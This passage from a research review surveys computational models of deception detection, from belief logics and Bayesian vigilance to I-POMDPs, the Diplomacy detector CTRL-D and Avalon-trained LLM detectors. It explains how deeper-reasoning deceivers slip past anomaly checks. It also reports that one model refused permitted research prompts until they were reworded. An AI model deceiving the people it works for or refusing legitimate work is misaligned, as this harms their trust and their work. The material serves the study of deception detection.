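| p is true | Paltering | False belief |

The original has nine rows, because it also distinguishes what the speaker thinks the hearer believes. This matters for pandering, which is saying what the listener wants to hear. Suppose a politician at a rally in Detroit remarks that Michigan has beautiful trees. He is pandering if he says it because he thinks his audience wants him to believe it, regardless of whether he or they believe it. For Jones and Pratt, that is B_b B_a G_b B_a p, which means Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to believe p.

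The pattern is distinctive enough for a program to have a special rule for spotting it, but it is also deeply nested. Lee and Wilks report that Lee had earlier studied recorded dialogues and found no exchange that needed more than two levels of nested belief. If the speakers in those dialogues were mostly cooperating, the study is weak evidence of how deeply a detector of deception must reason.

FIDE defines lying by the two facts in the table, that the speaker disbelieves what he says and has an ulterior motive. He doesn't have to intend the hearer to believe him, so the definition includes a lie meant for an eavesdropper, which the formula by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig leaves out. Bluffing is harder to recognise because the bluffer's motive could be almost anything, and there is no characteristic pattern of beliefs and goals to look for.

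Jones believes that Smith earned his promotion, so default ascription leads him to assume that Pratt believes it too. When Pratt blames cronyism, that assumption already places Pratt in the top row of the table, as a liar or someone who has misspoken. To treat Pratt as honestly mistaken, Jones must first add a contrary belief to Pratt's store, and FIDE has no rule for when to do that. ViewGen has the opposite bias, since its usual default is that speakers believe what they say. In both systems, the default determines whether the hearer takes the speaker to believe the statement, unless the hearer has other evidence about the speaker.

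The table also covers only statements that the hearer disbelieves. A car dealer who truthfully praises a car's wheels to distract the buyer from its engine is paltering, but the buyer may believe the remark and so have no reason to consult the table.

### A recipe without a procedure

Isaac and Bridewell end with six steps for a hearer:

1. Cross off any kinds of ignorance and deception that the context makes implausible. Bluffing is common at the water cooler but unlikely on the witness stand.
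2. Decide how much detail the next action requires.
3. Check whether what is already known fits a special rule, such as the one for pandering.
4. Ask whether the speaker has an ulterior motive.
5. Ask what the speaker thinks of his own statement.
6. If the answer is still too vague to act on, suppose a motive or a belief, whichever is missing, and go back to step 3.

The second step can save a lot of work. An emergency physician needs to know only whether the patient is lying. A family doctor may also need to know why, because a patient who plans to sell the Vicodin should get none, while an addict needs treatment.

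The first can save even more. If Jones rules out misspeaking, ignorance and paltering, and sets pandering aside, each row of the table has one entry left, so he can infer Pratt's motive from Pratt's belief. Suppose he knows that Pratt was away last month and has no inside knowledge of the promotion. Jones would conclude that Pratt is bluffing, and so has an ulterior motive. But this conclusion assumes that Pratt wasn't fishing for information, which was one of the possibilities Jones wanted to test.

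Steps 4 and 5 restate the original problem, and in step 6 the hearer has to guess. Isaac and Bridewell acknowledge this, calling the recipe "far from a well defined computational procedure". They had earlier described FIDE's features as "both necessary and sufficient for a mindreading system to detect deception". Their examples support only the weaker claim that FIDE can represent each state of mind differently once somebody has worked out which one applies. They drew diagrams for false belief, lying and pandering, left the other cases as an exercise for the reader, and did not test any of this on recorded conversations.

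The 2011 version had not been implemented either, and Bridewell and Isaac named implementation as an obvious next step. They hoped to connect the framework to a program that performs abduction, which is inference from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it. Bridewell and Langley had described such a program and reported some initial results in *A Computational Account of Everyday Abductive Inference*. Bridewell and Isaac conjectured that this program would handle contradictory beliefs better than a deductive system would.

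### When other norms outrank honesty

In 2018 Bridewell and Isaac returned to the subject in a pair of blog posts. *Reasoning About Deceit* argues that a hearer needs both a theory of mind and a representation of the norms that govern what people say. These norms include truthfulness, politeness, brevity and relevance, and speakers have to rank them when they conflict.

Their example is a man who asks a friend whether he is a great singer. The friend says he is the best, but the judges of a television talent show later laugh at him. Either the friend can't tell good singing from bad or he lied to be kind. The wording of his answer doesn't help decide between the two, but if the friend otherwise shows good taste in music, a kind lie is the better explanation.

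Bridewell and Isaac reserve "deception proper" for cases in which an ulterior motive, such as selling a car, outranks the standing norms. A hearer applying this distinction needs to know how the speaker ranks politeness and honesty, as well as what he believes and wants. People may also rank the norms differently without realising it. In the second post, Bridewell and Isaac describe a brother and sister arguing about the size of the crowd at a presidential inauguration. She cites the numbers, and he replies that those are her facts, not his. If he is defending his political loyalties, a detector that classified him as lying or misinformed would misdescribe the dispute, and correcting his figures would not end it.

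### Agents that deceive each other

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a working program that uses small, explicit models of other minds, but it was written for the deceiver. Its agents run in Jason, a platform for programming agents that have beliefs and goals. In the example, Donald is a car dealer who wants Ivan to buy a BMW that Donald believes is unsafe. Ivan doesn't know whether the car is safe, so he asks. Donald knows that if Ivan believes the car is safe, he will conclude that he should buy it.

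Donald adds each possible answer to his model of Ivan's beliefs and works out what Ivan would conclude. Only "it is safe" leads to a sale. He then estimates his chance of success by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how much Ivan trusts him, how skilled he is at communicating (including reading that trust), and how confident he is in his model of Ivan. If all three are 0.8, the result is about 0.51. A cautious Donald lies only if the result is at least 0.75, but a reckless one needs just 0.25, so the reckless Donald says the car is safe. Ivan is sceptical and believes only people he trusts at 0.75 or more. He trusts Donald at 0.8, so he believes the lie.

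When Ivan's trust falls to 0.4, Donald's estimate drops to about 0.26, and a cautious Donald decides to tell the truth. He says that the car isn't safe. Ivan doesn't trust him, so he takes this for a lie, concludes that the car is safe and decides to buy it. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and warn that sceptical agents can deceive themselves. The result depends on their rule that a distrustful hearer believes the opposite of what he hears. If Ivan had ignored the answer, he would have remained undecided and had no reason to buy.

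The program shows that agents can run on models of this kind, although Sarkadi and colleagues supplied the models and the three numbers themselves. It does much less to help the hearer detect deception. One of its rules makes an agent infer that speakers believe whatever they tell it, which is the inference a detector must question. For simplicity, the agents also model only one another's beliefs, so Ivan cannot represent the fact that a car dealer wants to sell cars. Sarkadi and colleagues did not build an interrogator that can simulate the speaker and detect deception, leaving that to future work.

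Some of the same researchers have since turned to the methods that deceivers use. *Inside Deception* (Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where specialists in fields from cybersecurity to marketing examined 21 factors that help people deceive others. The report concentrates on two of these factors, which are repeating a falsehood through several channels and pressuring the target through trust, ego, urgency or the apparent agreement of others. The researchers aim to formalise such factors so that an AI system can detect attempts at manipulation. A hearer can notice repetition or urgency without first working out what the speaker believes, though honest people also repeat themselves and hurry others.

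## The case for probabilities and incentives

Urgency is evidence of deception only if deceivers use it more often than honest people do. A hearer who knew how much more often they use it could work out how much more suspicious to be of an urgent speaker. Supporters of the probabilistic view want hearers to treat every statement this way, asking what kind of speaker would say it and what that speaker stands to gain.

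### The listener's update

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, describe a listener who assigns a probability to each way the world might be and revises it after each statement. For a state of the world s and a statement u, the rule is

Pr(s | u) ∝ Pr(u | s) × Pr(s).

Pr(s) is the hearer's belief in s before hearing u, and Pr(s | u) is his belief afterward. Pr(u | s) is the chance that this speaker would say u if s were the case. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The hearer multiplies Pr(u | s) by Pr(s) for every state, then scales the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, and its theory of mind is in Pr(u | s), the hearer's model of the speaker.

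The rule gives the probability of a lie, which the logical model of Liar's Dice could not. When player A announces heads, the products are 1 × ½ for heads and ⅓ × ½ for tails. The tails product is a quarter of their sum, so the chance of a lie is one in four.

Abdulhai and colleagues give their listener a naive model of the speaker, in which anything the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.05, a listener with no opinion of his own becomes 95% sure of whatever he hears, no matter who says it. To be harder to fool, the listener needs a model in which speakers' interests affect what they say.

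### The same advice from an honest and a self-interested speaker

Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) proposed such a model in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, and *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) develops and tests it. The model describes how we keep track of the intentions and incentives that bias what people tell us, an ability that Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) call motivational vigilance.

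The speaker in this model recommends an action to the hearer. He cares about the hearer's reward from that action, R_L, and about his own, R_S, in proportions set by his benevolence λ:

R = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S.

λ is 0 for a purely selfish speaker and 1 for a pure altruist. The chance that a speaker gives a piece of advice is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the combined reward he expects from giving it and β measures how reliably he chooses the better option.

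Suppose Pratt recommends one of two credit cards to Jones. Pratt knows which card is better for Jones, but Jones starts out giving each card a 50% chance of being the better one. The better card is worth 1 to Jones and the other is worth 0. Pratt earns a referral bonus, also worth 1, on only one of the cards, and that is the card he recommends. He expects Jones to follow his advice, and β is 2. An altruistic Pratt would recommend the bonus card with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, if it is the better card, and about 0.12 if it is the worse one. A selfish Pratt cares only about the bonus, so he would recommend that card with probability 0.88 in either case.

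| Pratt's motives | Chance he recommends the card if it is better | Chance he recommends it if it is worse | Jones's new belief that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic (λ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 88% |
| Mixed (λ = 0.5) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 64% |
| Selfish (λ = 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 | 50% |

Pratt says the same thing in all three rows. If his motives were mixed but there were no bonus, Jones's belief would rise to 73% rather than 64%. The bonus "explains away" the advice because, unless Pratt is an altruist, it gives him a reason to recommend the card that has nothing to do with its quality.

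Jones will rarely know Pratt's motives so exactly. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that Pratt is altruistic and a 20% chance that he is selfish. An altruistic Pratt recommends this card half the time on average, and a selfish one does so 88% of the time. The recommendation therefore raises Jones's estimate that Pratt is selfish from 20% to 31%. Jones is now 76% sure that the card is better. The other 24% includes a 15% chance that a selfish Pratt knowingly recommended the worse card, and the rest is the chance that an altruistic Pratt made a mistake.

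Unlike an announcement in van Ditmarsch's models, Pratt's recommendation can make Jones more suspicious. But Jones must already think Pratt might be selfish, because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever Pratt says.

### How well the model fits people

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two experiments on whether people reason like this. In one, 626 American adults judged advice about credit cards, houses and medicines. The credit card advice came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who would receive either no bonus or one of $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. Across the sixteen combinations of adviser and bonus, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average human judgment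 ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the scenario. In the other experiment, with 555 participants, a larger incentive increased trust when the adviser and the participant shared the pay-off. The model predicts this increase, but a rule of distrusting anyone with something to gain does not.

The close fit is evidence about how people combine what they believe about a speaker's motives. The researchers fed the model participants' own ratings of each adviser's benevolence and incentives, and fitted three further parameters to the data. They did not ask anyone to tell a real liar from a real friend, so the result is compatible with people's poor record at detecting lies in the laboratory.

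The approach also applies to paltering, even when the hearer has no reason to doubt that the statement is true. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher with drug-company funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. A hearer who models her as keen to promote the drug can reason that she would have said "most" if it were true. Human listeners may not reason this way. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), recent research finds that they are not on guard against speakers who exploit their inferences.

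### Where the probabilities come from

Jones's conclusions are only as good as his estimate of how often each kind of speaker would say what Pratt said. He could base that estimate on the speaker's past. *Dartmouth Engineers Develop New Way to Know Liars' Intent* (Bonette, 2019) describes an early method of this kind by Deqing Li and Eugene Santos. They designed an algorithm to detect intent to mislead, as distinct from honest error, by measuring how far a speaker's reasoning departed from his past arguments. They used a survey of 100 people's opinions on controversial topics and a set of 1,200 hotel reviews, a third of them fictitious. The method needed a lot of data about how a speaker normally argues, which a physician meeting a new patient wouldn't have.

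A program could instead take its expectations about people's motives from a language model. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) found that models trained to be helpful and harmless attribute less self-interest and harmful intent to a whistleblower than people do. If people's judgments are more accurate, a program that used the models' expectations would start out too trusting.

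### What perfect imitation hides

Even a hearer with perfect estimates can fail. Let D be the hypothesis that the speaker is a deceiver and H the hypothesis that he is honest. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(D | u) / Pr(H | u) = Pr(u | D) / Pr(u | H) × Pr(D) / Pr(H).

If deceivers say u exactly as often as honest speakers do, the ratio Pr(u | D) / Pr(u | H) is 1, and the hearer ends with the same odds he started with. Suppose one in ten patients who report a headache is lying to get drugs, and these patients have learned to describe a headache just as people in pain do. The physician can question a patient for an hour, and the chance that the patient is lying will still be one in ten. No analysis of the answers would help her, because both groups give the same ones.

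A deceiver usually has to give something up to imitate an honest adviser. In the credit card example, a selfish Pratt recommends the card 88% of the time, while an altruist recommends it half the time. To pass for an altruist, Pratt would have to recommend the other card more often and give up some of his bonuses. If he gave up exactly the bonuses an altruist would forgo, he would no longer be misleading Jones. A profitable deception must therefore differ from honest advice in some way, though perhaps only in facts the hearer can't check.

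In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) work out how a penalty for exaggerating affects what a hearer can learn. In their game, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and reports a number to a receiver, who has to guess the true one. The sender wants her guess to be too high by a fixed amount, but his penalty grows the more he exaggerates. When the true number is low, he exaggerates in a predictable way and gives a different report for each number, so the receiver can work out the true number and his false reports don't mislead her.

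This stops working for high numbers, because the sender cannot report more than 1. When the true number is above a cut-off, which is about 0.31 in one of Zhang and Zhu's examples, he always prefers to report 1. A larger penalty for exaggerating, relative to how far he wants to mislead the receiver, moves the cut-off closer to 1. Wherever he uses the same message for a range of numbers, the receiver learns only that the number lies in that range, and she has to investigate to learn more. In another of their examples, an investigation that gives the right answer 90% of the time reduces her expected loss from 0.04 to 0.02.

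### Planning with models of other minds

A hearer can also learn from what a speaker does over several exchanges, and can act to protect himself. Researchers often model this kind of problem as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of planning under uncertainty. It specifies the possible states of the world, the agent's actions and how they change the state, the possible observations and their likelihoods, and the reward for each action in each state. The agent doesn't know the true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state and uses those probabilities to choose its actions.

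In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize worth 10 is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and reveals the tiger's position with 85% accuracy. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so it is better to listen again. After two growls from the left, the agent is 97% sure the tiger is there, and opening the right-hand door has an expected value of about 6.7.

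Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extend this to interactive POMDPs, in which the agent is also uncertain about other agents. Each state combines a state of the physical world with a model of the other agent. That model may be simple, such as a fixed habit, or include the other agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities. Agents cannot observe or change one another's models directly, so they have to infer them from behaviour. In a two-player tiger game, the tiger may move whenever either player opens a door, so a player who hears a door creak should discount the growls she heard earlier. How much she trusts the creak depends on whether she thinks the other player was ready to open a door.

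The other agent's model can contain a model of the first agent, and so on without end. No program can compute this infinite nesting exactly, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit its depth. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise. At level 1 it has beliefs about level-0 agents, and at level 2 it can also model level-1 agents. Each extra level multiplies the work. With ten models at each of three levels, the agent has to solve on the order of a thousand ordinary POMDPs.

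The limit also leaves every agent open to exploitation by one that reasons more deeply. A level-1 hearer has no hypothesis that matches a level-2 speaker. Applying Bayes' rule only moves probability among his wrong hypotheses, while the speaker can simulate him and predict his response. He can't add the missing hypothesis, because he would then have to model someone who is modelling him in full, including his attempt to model them. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

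### A hearer who notices that something is wrong

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, look for a defence that doesn't require deeper reasoning. Their main test is a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as offered. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

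The receiver knows of three kinds of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are greedy. They start with low offers and raise them after a refusal, but one insists on keeping at least a tenth of the money and the other at least half. The receiver can soon tell whether a sender is greedy or random. He refuses a greedy sender's offers until they stop improving, but accepts anything from a random sender, because his answer won't affect the next offer.

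A greedy sender who reasons one level deeper can predict all this and pretend to be random. He opens with a generous offer, which a simple greedy sender would almost never make, and then cuts his offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting because a random sender is equally likely to make any of the eleven possible offers, so a run of low offers is as probable as any other run and never counts against the idea that the sender is random. In the simulations, the deceiver kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected.

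The receiver's mistake is to compare his hypotheses only with one another. "Random" fits better than "greedy", so he believes it, although neither fits well. Alon and colleagues therefore add two checks of whether the sender's behaviour fits each known kind of sender at all:

- **Typical behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers that such a sender might make and compresses each one with gzip, a program for shrinking files. He then compresses the real sequence. Repetitive sequences shrink more than varied ones, so a long run of identical low offers stands out.
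- **Expected reward.** The receiver simulates how much he should have earned from such a sender by now, and checks whether his actual earnings fall within the normal range.

The receiver permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. Once he has ruled out all of them, he stops acting on his beliefs about the sender and switches to another policy, which in this game is to refuse every further offer. This hurts both players. The deeper sender can foresee it, so he has a reason to behave better from the start.

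With one choice of settings, the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver still posed as random, but he had to vary his offers and pay enough to keep the receiver's earnings plausible. The receiver's earnings improved less reliably. Without the checks, he earned about 0.1 a round from a deceiver. The best settings doubled this when the deceiver insisted on only a tenth of the money. When the deceiver insisted on half, all but the most lenient setting left the receiver with less than 0.1, because the game broke down early. The deceiver also lost heavily, so the gain in fairness came partly from both players earning less.

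The checks often raise false alarms, leading the receiver to reject senders whose offers really are random. The probability of this is somewhat below one half at the most lenient settings and close to one at the strictest. Even lenient settings reduced the receiver's earnings from such senders from 0.5 to about 0.4 a round. Alon and colleagues call the mechanism "overly aggressive" and find no settings that work best against every kind of sender.

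Their other test is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One of two versions is picked at random. The row player may know which, but the column player doesn't. Each cell shows what the row player wins from the column player.

| Version and row | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Version 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Version 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
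| Version 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A simple row player who knows the game is version 1 plays top. The column player works out that it is version 1 and chooses middle, so nobody wins anything. A deceptive row player begins with bottom, as if the game were version 2, and the column player chooses left and loses 4. But a column player who reasons more deeply will recognise the bluff and choose right, which wins him 2 whenever the row player plays bottom.

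The deceptive row player is now the victim. The players learn their winnings only at the end, so the check on rewards can't help him, but the typical-behaviour check shows him that the column player isn't acting like anyone he can model. He switches to top, the row whose worst result is least bad and the one the simple player would choose. The column player's best reply is middle, and both players get nothing.

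In both games, an alarm means only that the other player doesn't match any known model. Alon and colleagues treat it as a sign of a deeper reasoner because they assume that the hearer's models have no other faults. Outside the simulations, an honest person could set it off by having unusual habits or being more generous than expected. Alon and colleagues accept that a deceiver who imitates a known type perfectly would escape detection. A deceiver who knows the checks can calculate how far he can go without triggering them, so the checks mainly reduce how much he can gain while staying hidden.

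### Offers that are too good to be true

Alon and colleagues' agents make offers and choose rows but don't talk. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis of incentives to written messages in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, so a player can promise one thing and do another.

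Their detector, CTRL-D, first translates the proposal in a message into a logical form that records what the speaker wants the hearer to do and what he promises to do himself. It then estimates what each player stands to gain, using the value function of CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy at a human level. This function predicts a player's future reward from a position and a set of moves.

Let h be the move the hearer was planning and h′ the move the speaker proposes. Let s′ be the move the speaker promises and s the move the speaker may make instead. The hearer's expected reward from a pair of moves is u_b(h, s), and the speaker's is u_a(h, s). CTRL-D calculates three numbers.

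| Sign | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | u_b(h′, s′) − u_b(h, s′) | What the hearer gains by agreeing if the speaker keeps his promise |
| Switch | u_b(h′, s′) − u_b(h′, s) | What the hearer loses if he agrees and the speaker breaks his promise |
| Edge | u_a(h′, s) − u_a(h, s) | What the speaker gains if the hearer agrees and the speaker follows his own plan |

Suppose Austria asks its ally Italy for help. If Austria keeps its word, Italy can expect a reward of 30 by helping and 20 by following its own plan, so the bait is 10. If Italy helps and Austria betrays it, Italy's reward falls to 10, so the switch is 20. If Austria follows its own plan, it can expect 35 with Italy's help and 20 without it, so the edge, which measures Austria's ulterior motive, is 15. A neural network combines these three numbers with a representation of the message's wording to predict whether the message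 is a lie.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CTRL-D on 1,000 messages from games between people, who marked their own lies as they played. Of these messages, 80 were lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| CTRL-D with logical forms corrected by hand | 0.960 | 0.300 |
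| Earlier neural network using messages and the balance of power | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Language model judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Language model comparing promises with CICERO's predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 |

CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. This precision makes its warnings worth heeding, though 20 messages is a small sample. The language model that judged messages directly caught more than half of the lies, but it flagged 45.5% of all messages to do so. That model was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, far weaker than current models, so the comparison is weak evidence of what language models can do now. Wongkamjan and colleagues also did not include the same classifier without the three incentive values in their comparison, so it is unclear how much of CTRL-D's success comes from incentives and how much from wording.

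CTRL-D missed 61 lies. Of these, 41, such as false excuses and false assurances of loyalty, contained no proposal for it to evaluate. Correcting the logical forms of the other 20 by hand let it catch only five more. Its one false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its promise.

Nobody had labelled the lies in a larger collection of games involving people and CICERO, so Wongkamjan and colleagues had reviewers compare the promises in flagged messages with the speakers' final moves. CTRL-D's precision was 0.727, against 0.282 for the language model that compared promises with predicted moves. The researchers could not measure recall. The reviewers could see that a speaker had broken a promise but not whether he had intended to break it when he made it, so some of the broken promises counted as lies may have been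 changes of mind.

Incentives are unusually easy to calculate in Diplomacy, because the rules define winning and CICERO has learned which positions lead to it. Jones has no such program for the office. He would have to estimate what Pratt gains by calling Smith's promotion cronyism, and if Pratt just enjoys arguing, there may be no gain that Jones can see.

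## The case for detectors learned from dialogue

A program trained on past conversations needs examples of deception, but it doesn't have to calculate what Pratt gains. It can use any patterns in those examples that distinguish deceivers from honest speakers. It might also improve on Isaac and Bridewell's method, which leaves a hearer who can't find an explanation to guess. A language model can generate an explanation for almost any remark, and supporters think training can make those explanations accurate without anyone writing a logic of belief by hand.

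*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of game dialogues labelled with the speakers' tactics and a hearer's reasoning. It counts a speaker as deceiving someone if he intentionally leads her to form or keep a belief he thinks is false, in order to advance his own goal.

### A simplified game of Avalon

Avalon is a party game of hidden loyalties. The simplified version has three Good players and two Evil ones. The Evil players know who everyone is, while each Good player knows only her own side. One Good player, the Investigator, has to identify the two Evil players.

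In each round, a leader picks two or three players for a quest, and everyone votes on the team. Saad and colleagues arranged for every team to be approved. Each team member then secretly plays a PASS or FAIL card, and the quest fails if anyone plays FAIL. Good players always play PASS, while evil players may play either card, sometimes choosing PASS to avoid suspicion. The players then discuss what happened, with the Investigator speaking last. The first side to win three quests wins the game, so a game lasts three to five rounds.

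Sometimes the Investigator can identify an Evil player by logic alone. If she goes on a two-person quest that fails, her partner must be Evil, just as the rules of Anne and Bill's game gave Anne away. But the quest results identify both Evil players in only 12 of the 250 games. In the others, the Investigator also has to judge what people say.

### Thirty-seven tactics

Saad and colleagues sort the players' remarks into 37 tactics, grouped by how the speaker treats the facts and what he wants to achieve. The table gives one example from each group.

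| Treatment of the facts | Cooperative (Good only) | Defensive (either side) | Opportunistic (Evil only) | Adversarial (Evil only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares them openly | Evidence sharing | Self-justification | Overstated contribution | Truthful misdirection |
| Frames them by omission or emphasis | Pragmatic silence | Half-truths | Cherry-picking | Strategic omission |
| Doesn't care about them | Over-explaining | Vague filler | Bullshitting | Confusion tactics |
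| Contradicts them | Honest mistake | Deflection | Strategic fabrication | Hard lying |

The scheme includes categories for bluffing (bullshitting), paltering (truthful misdirection) and honest error. Outright lies are rare. Of the 1,610 remarks that use Evil-only tactics, 122 contradict the facts, while 515 are classed as sharing them openly. This agrees with the logicians' advice that misleading people with the truth is safer than lying. But a language model chose most of the tactics, so the counts are weak evidence of what human deceivers do.

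The labels also reveal which side a player is on, because every tactic except the defensive ones belongs to only one side. These one-sided tactics account for 86% of the labelled remarks. A program that learns to recognise cherry-picking in these games has therefore learned to recognise an Evil player, but outside the game honest people cherry-pick too.

### The Investigator's reasoning

The Investigator sees the remarks and the record of quests and votes, but not the tactic labels. After each round she produces a reasoning trace with six parts:

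- two rival explanations of each player's behaviour, one assuming that the player is Good and the other that the player is Evil
- a level of suspicion for each player, which can be minimal, mild, moderate, strong or extreme
- what each player believes
- what each strongly or extremely suspected player is trying to make others believe, and why
- a remark to the group
- the names of the suspected Evil players.

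The rival explanations are a form of abduction, which Bridewell and Isaac had also hoped to use. In one game, a two-person quest fails and a Good player accuses one of its members, who deflects. The Investigator decides the accused player is probably Evil, raises her suspicion to strong, and infers that he is counting on confusion to delay a firm accusation.

Saad and colleagues call the fourth part second-order belief. When it concerns what a suspect wants the Investigator to think, it has the form B_b G_a B_b p, which the physician used for the patient who wanted Vicodin. They stop at this depth because behavioural studies suggest that people mostly reason at the first or second order. Reserving this reasoning for strong suspects saves effort, but the Investigator then considers what a player wants her to believe only after something else has made her suspicious, so an Evil player who seems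 only mildly suspicious avoids that scrutiny.

### How language models wrote the games

A program assigned the roles so that each of the ten possible pairs of Evil players appeared in 25 games. It took the quest results from 20 preset sequences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote a version of the discussions. Both were given everyone's role, along with a tactic and skill level to follow for each player. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the better version and corrected or rewrote it where necessary. GPT-5.4, which was not given the roles, wrote two versions of the Investigator's reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose between them. This produced 5,000 remarks, 4,000 from the other players and 1,000 from the Investigator.

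By the end of the game, the chosen traces identify exactly the two Evil players in 93.2% of cases. In the 238 games where the quest results leave more than one possible pair, the traces are right 92.9% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a random choice among the remaining pairs. The dialogue must therefore contain a lot of information about who is Evil. But the models that wrote it had access to the answer, so it may contain more clues than real deceivers would reveal.

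The judge that chose the traces also had access to the roles. When both versions of a trace met all its criteria, which happened in 79% of cases, it chose the one closer to the truth. To check for bias, two people who didn't know the roles compared 100 pairs of traces. One agreed with the judge on 96 pairs and the other on 97, so access to the roles probably had little effect on its choices.

These checks provide much less evidence about the beliefs in the traces. For beliefs, the judge checked whether the required entries were present and appeared only for the right players. It had no record of the players' beliefs to compare the entries with, because one language model had written all four players' lines.

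### Results on generated games

Saad and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small eight-billion-parameter language model, on 225 of the games. The model first learned to imitate the chosen traces. It then produced 16 answers to each prompt, and a reinforcement-learning procedure rewarded the better ones. One version learned only the traces, and another also learned to name the other players' tactics.

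The remaining 25 games served as a test. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The table gives F1 for each detector's verdict at the end of the game, and the number of games in which it named both Evil players and nobody else.

| Detector | F1 | Games solved, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained on traces and tactics | 0.88 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on traces (average of three runs) | 0.86 | 16 |
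| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.80 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.74 | 16 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, asked for traces and tactics | 0.72 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 14 |
| Accusing all four other players | 0.67 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.62 | 12 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B, asked for traces | 0.58 | 6 |
| Accusing two players at random | 0.50 | About 4 |

Training clearly helps a small model on games of this kind. The comparison with frontier models is less informative, because the small detectors were trained on 225 games from the same generator and the frontier models were not. With only 25 test games, a lead of two games could also be luck. Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue 16 of the games, apparently because the prompt's references to reasoning traces looked like an attempt to extract its reasoning. It answered every round once Saad and colleagues reworded those references.

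Saad and colleagues didn't train a detector without the belief entries, so we can't tell from their results how much those entries contribute. The closest comparison is between two sets of rewards. Under the original set, a detector could earn the full reward for its suspicions by strongly suspecting everybody, and the version trained on traces accused about three of the four players in each round. Saad and colleagues then rewarded it for suspecting Evil players more than Good ones and for judging each player's side correctly. Its F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.86, and the share of games it solved rose from 33% to 64%. The reward for beliefs didn't change, so the improvement came from comparing verdicts with the true roles. The belief reward required only that the entries be present and that no player below strong suspicion have a second-order entry, so the detector was never rewarded for getting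 a belief right.

Learning to name tactics as well raised F1 only from 0.86 to 0.88, and Saad and colleagues trained that version only once.

### Results on human games

The detectors were also tested on 20 games between people, each with six players, two of them Evil. These games kept the special roles, such as Merlin, a Good player who knows who is Evil.

| Qwen3-8B detector | F1 over all 82 rounds | F1 at the end of the game | Games solved |
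|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, asked for traces | 0.46 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Untrained, asked for traces and tactics | 0.43 | 0.55 | 20% |
| Trained on traces | 0.60 | 0.72 | 40% |
| Trained on traces and tactics | 0.58 | 0.70 | 35% |

Every trained detector beat the untrained model over all rounds, mainly by missing fewer Evil players. But a hearer who accused all five other players in every round would score 0.57, close to the trained detectors' scores. By the end of the game, the detector trained on traces did better than this strategy, but it solved no more games than the untrained model given the same prompt. Saad and colleagues didn't run the frontier models on these games.

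The detectors also did better when told how many deceivers to look for. When the prompt for the human games didn't say how many names to give, the fully trained detectors solved an average of 3.4 games out of 20. They solved 6.6 with a longer prompt that gave the number and also included advice on weighing evidence. Jones doesn't know how many of his colleagues are deceiving him, and there may well be none.

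Early mistakes are another problem. During training, each prompt included the chosen traces from the two previous rounds, which were usually right, but in the test the detector had to build on its own earlier reasoning. When Saad and colleagues supplied the chosen traces instead, even the untrained model solved 72% of the generated games. This is unsurprising, since copying the previous round's verdict would have solved just as many.

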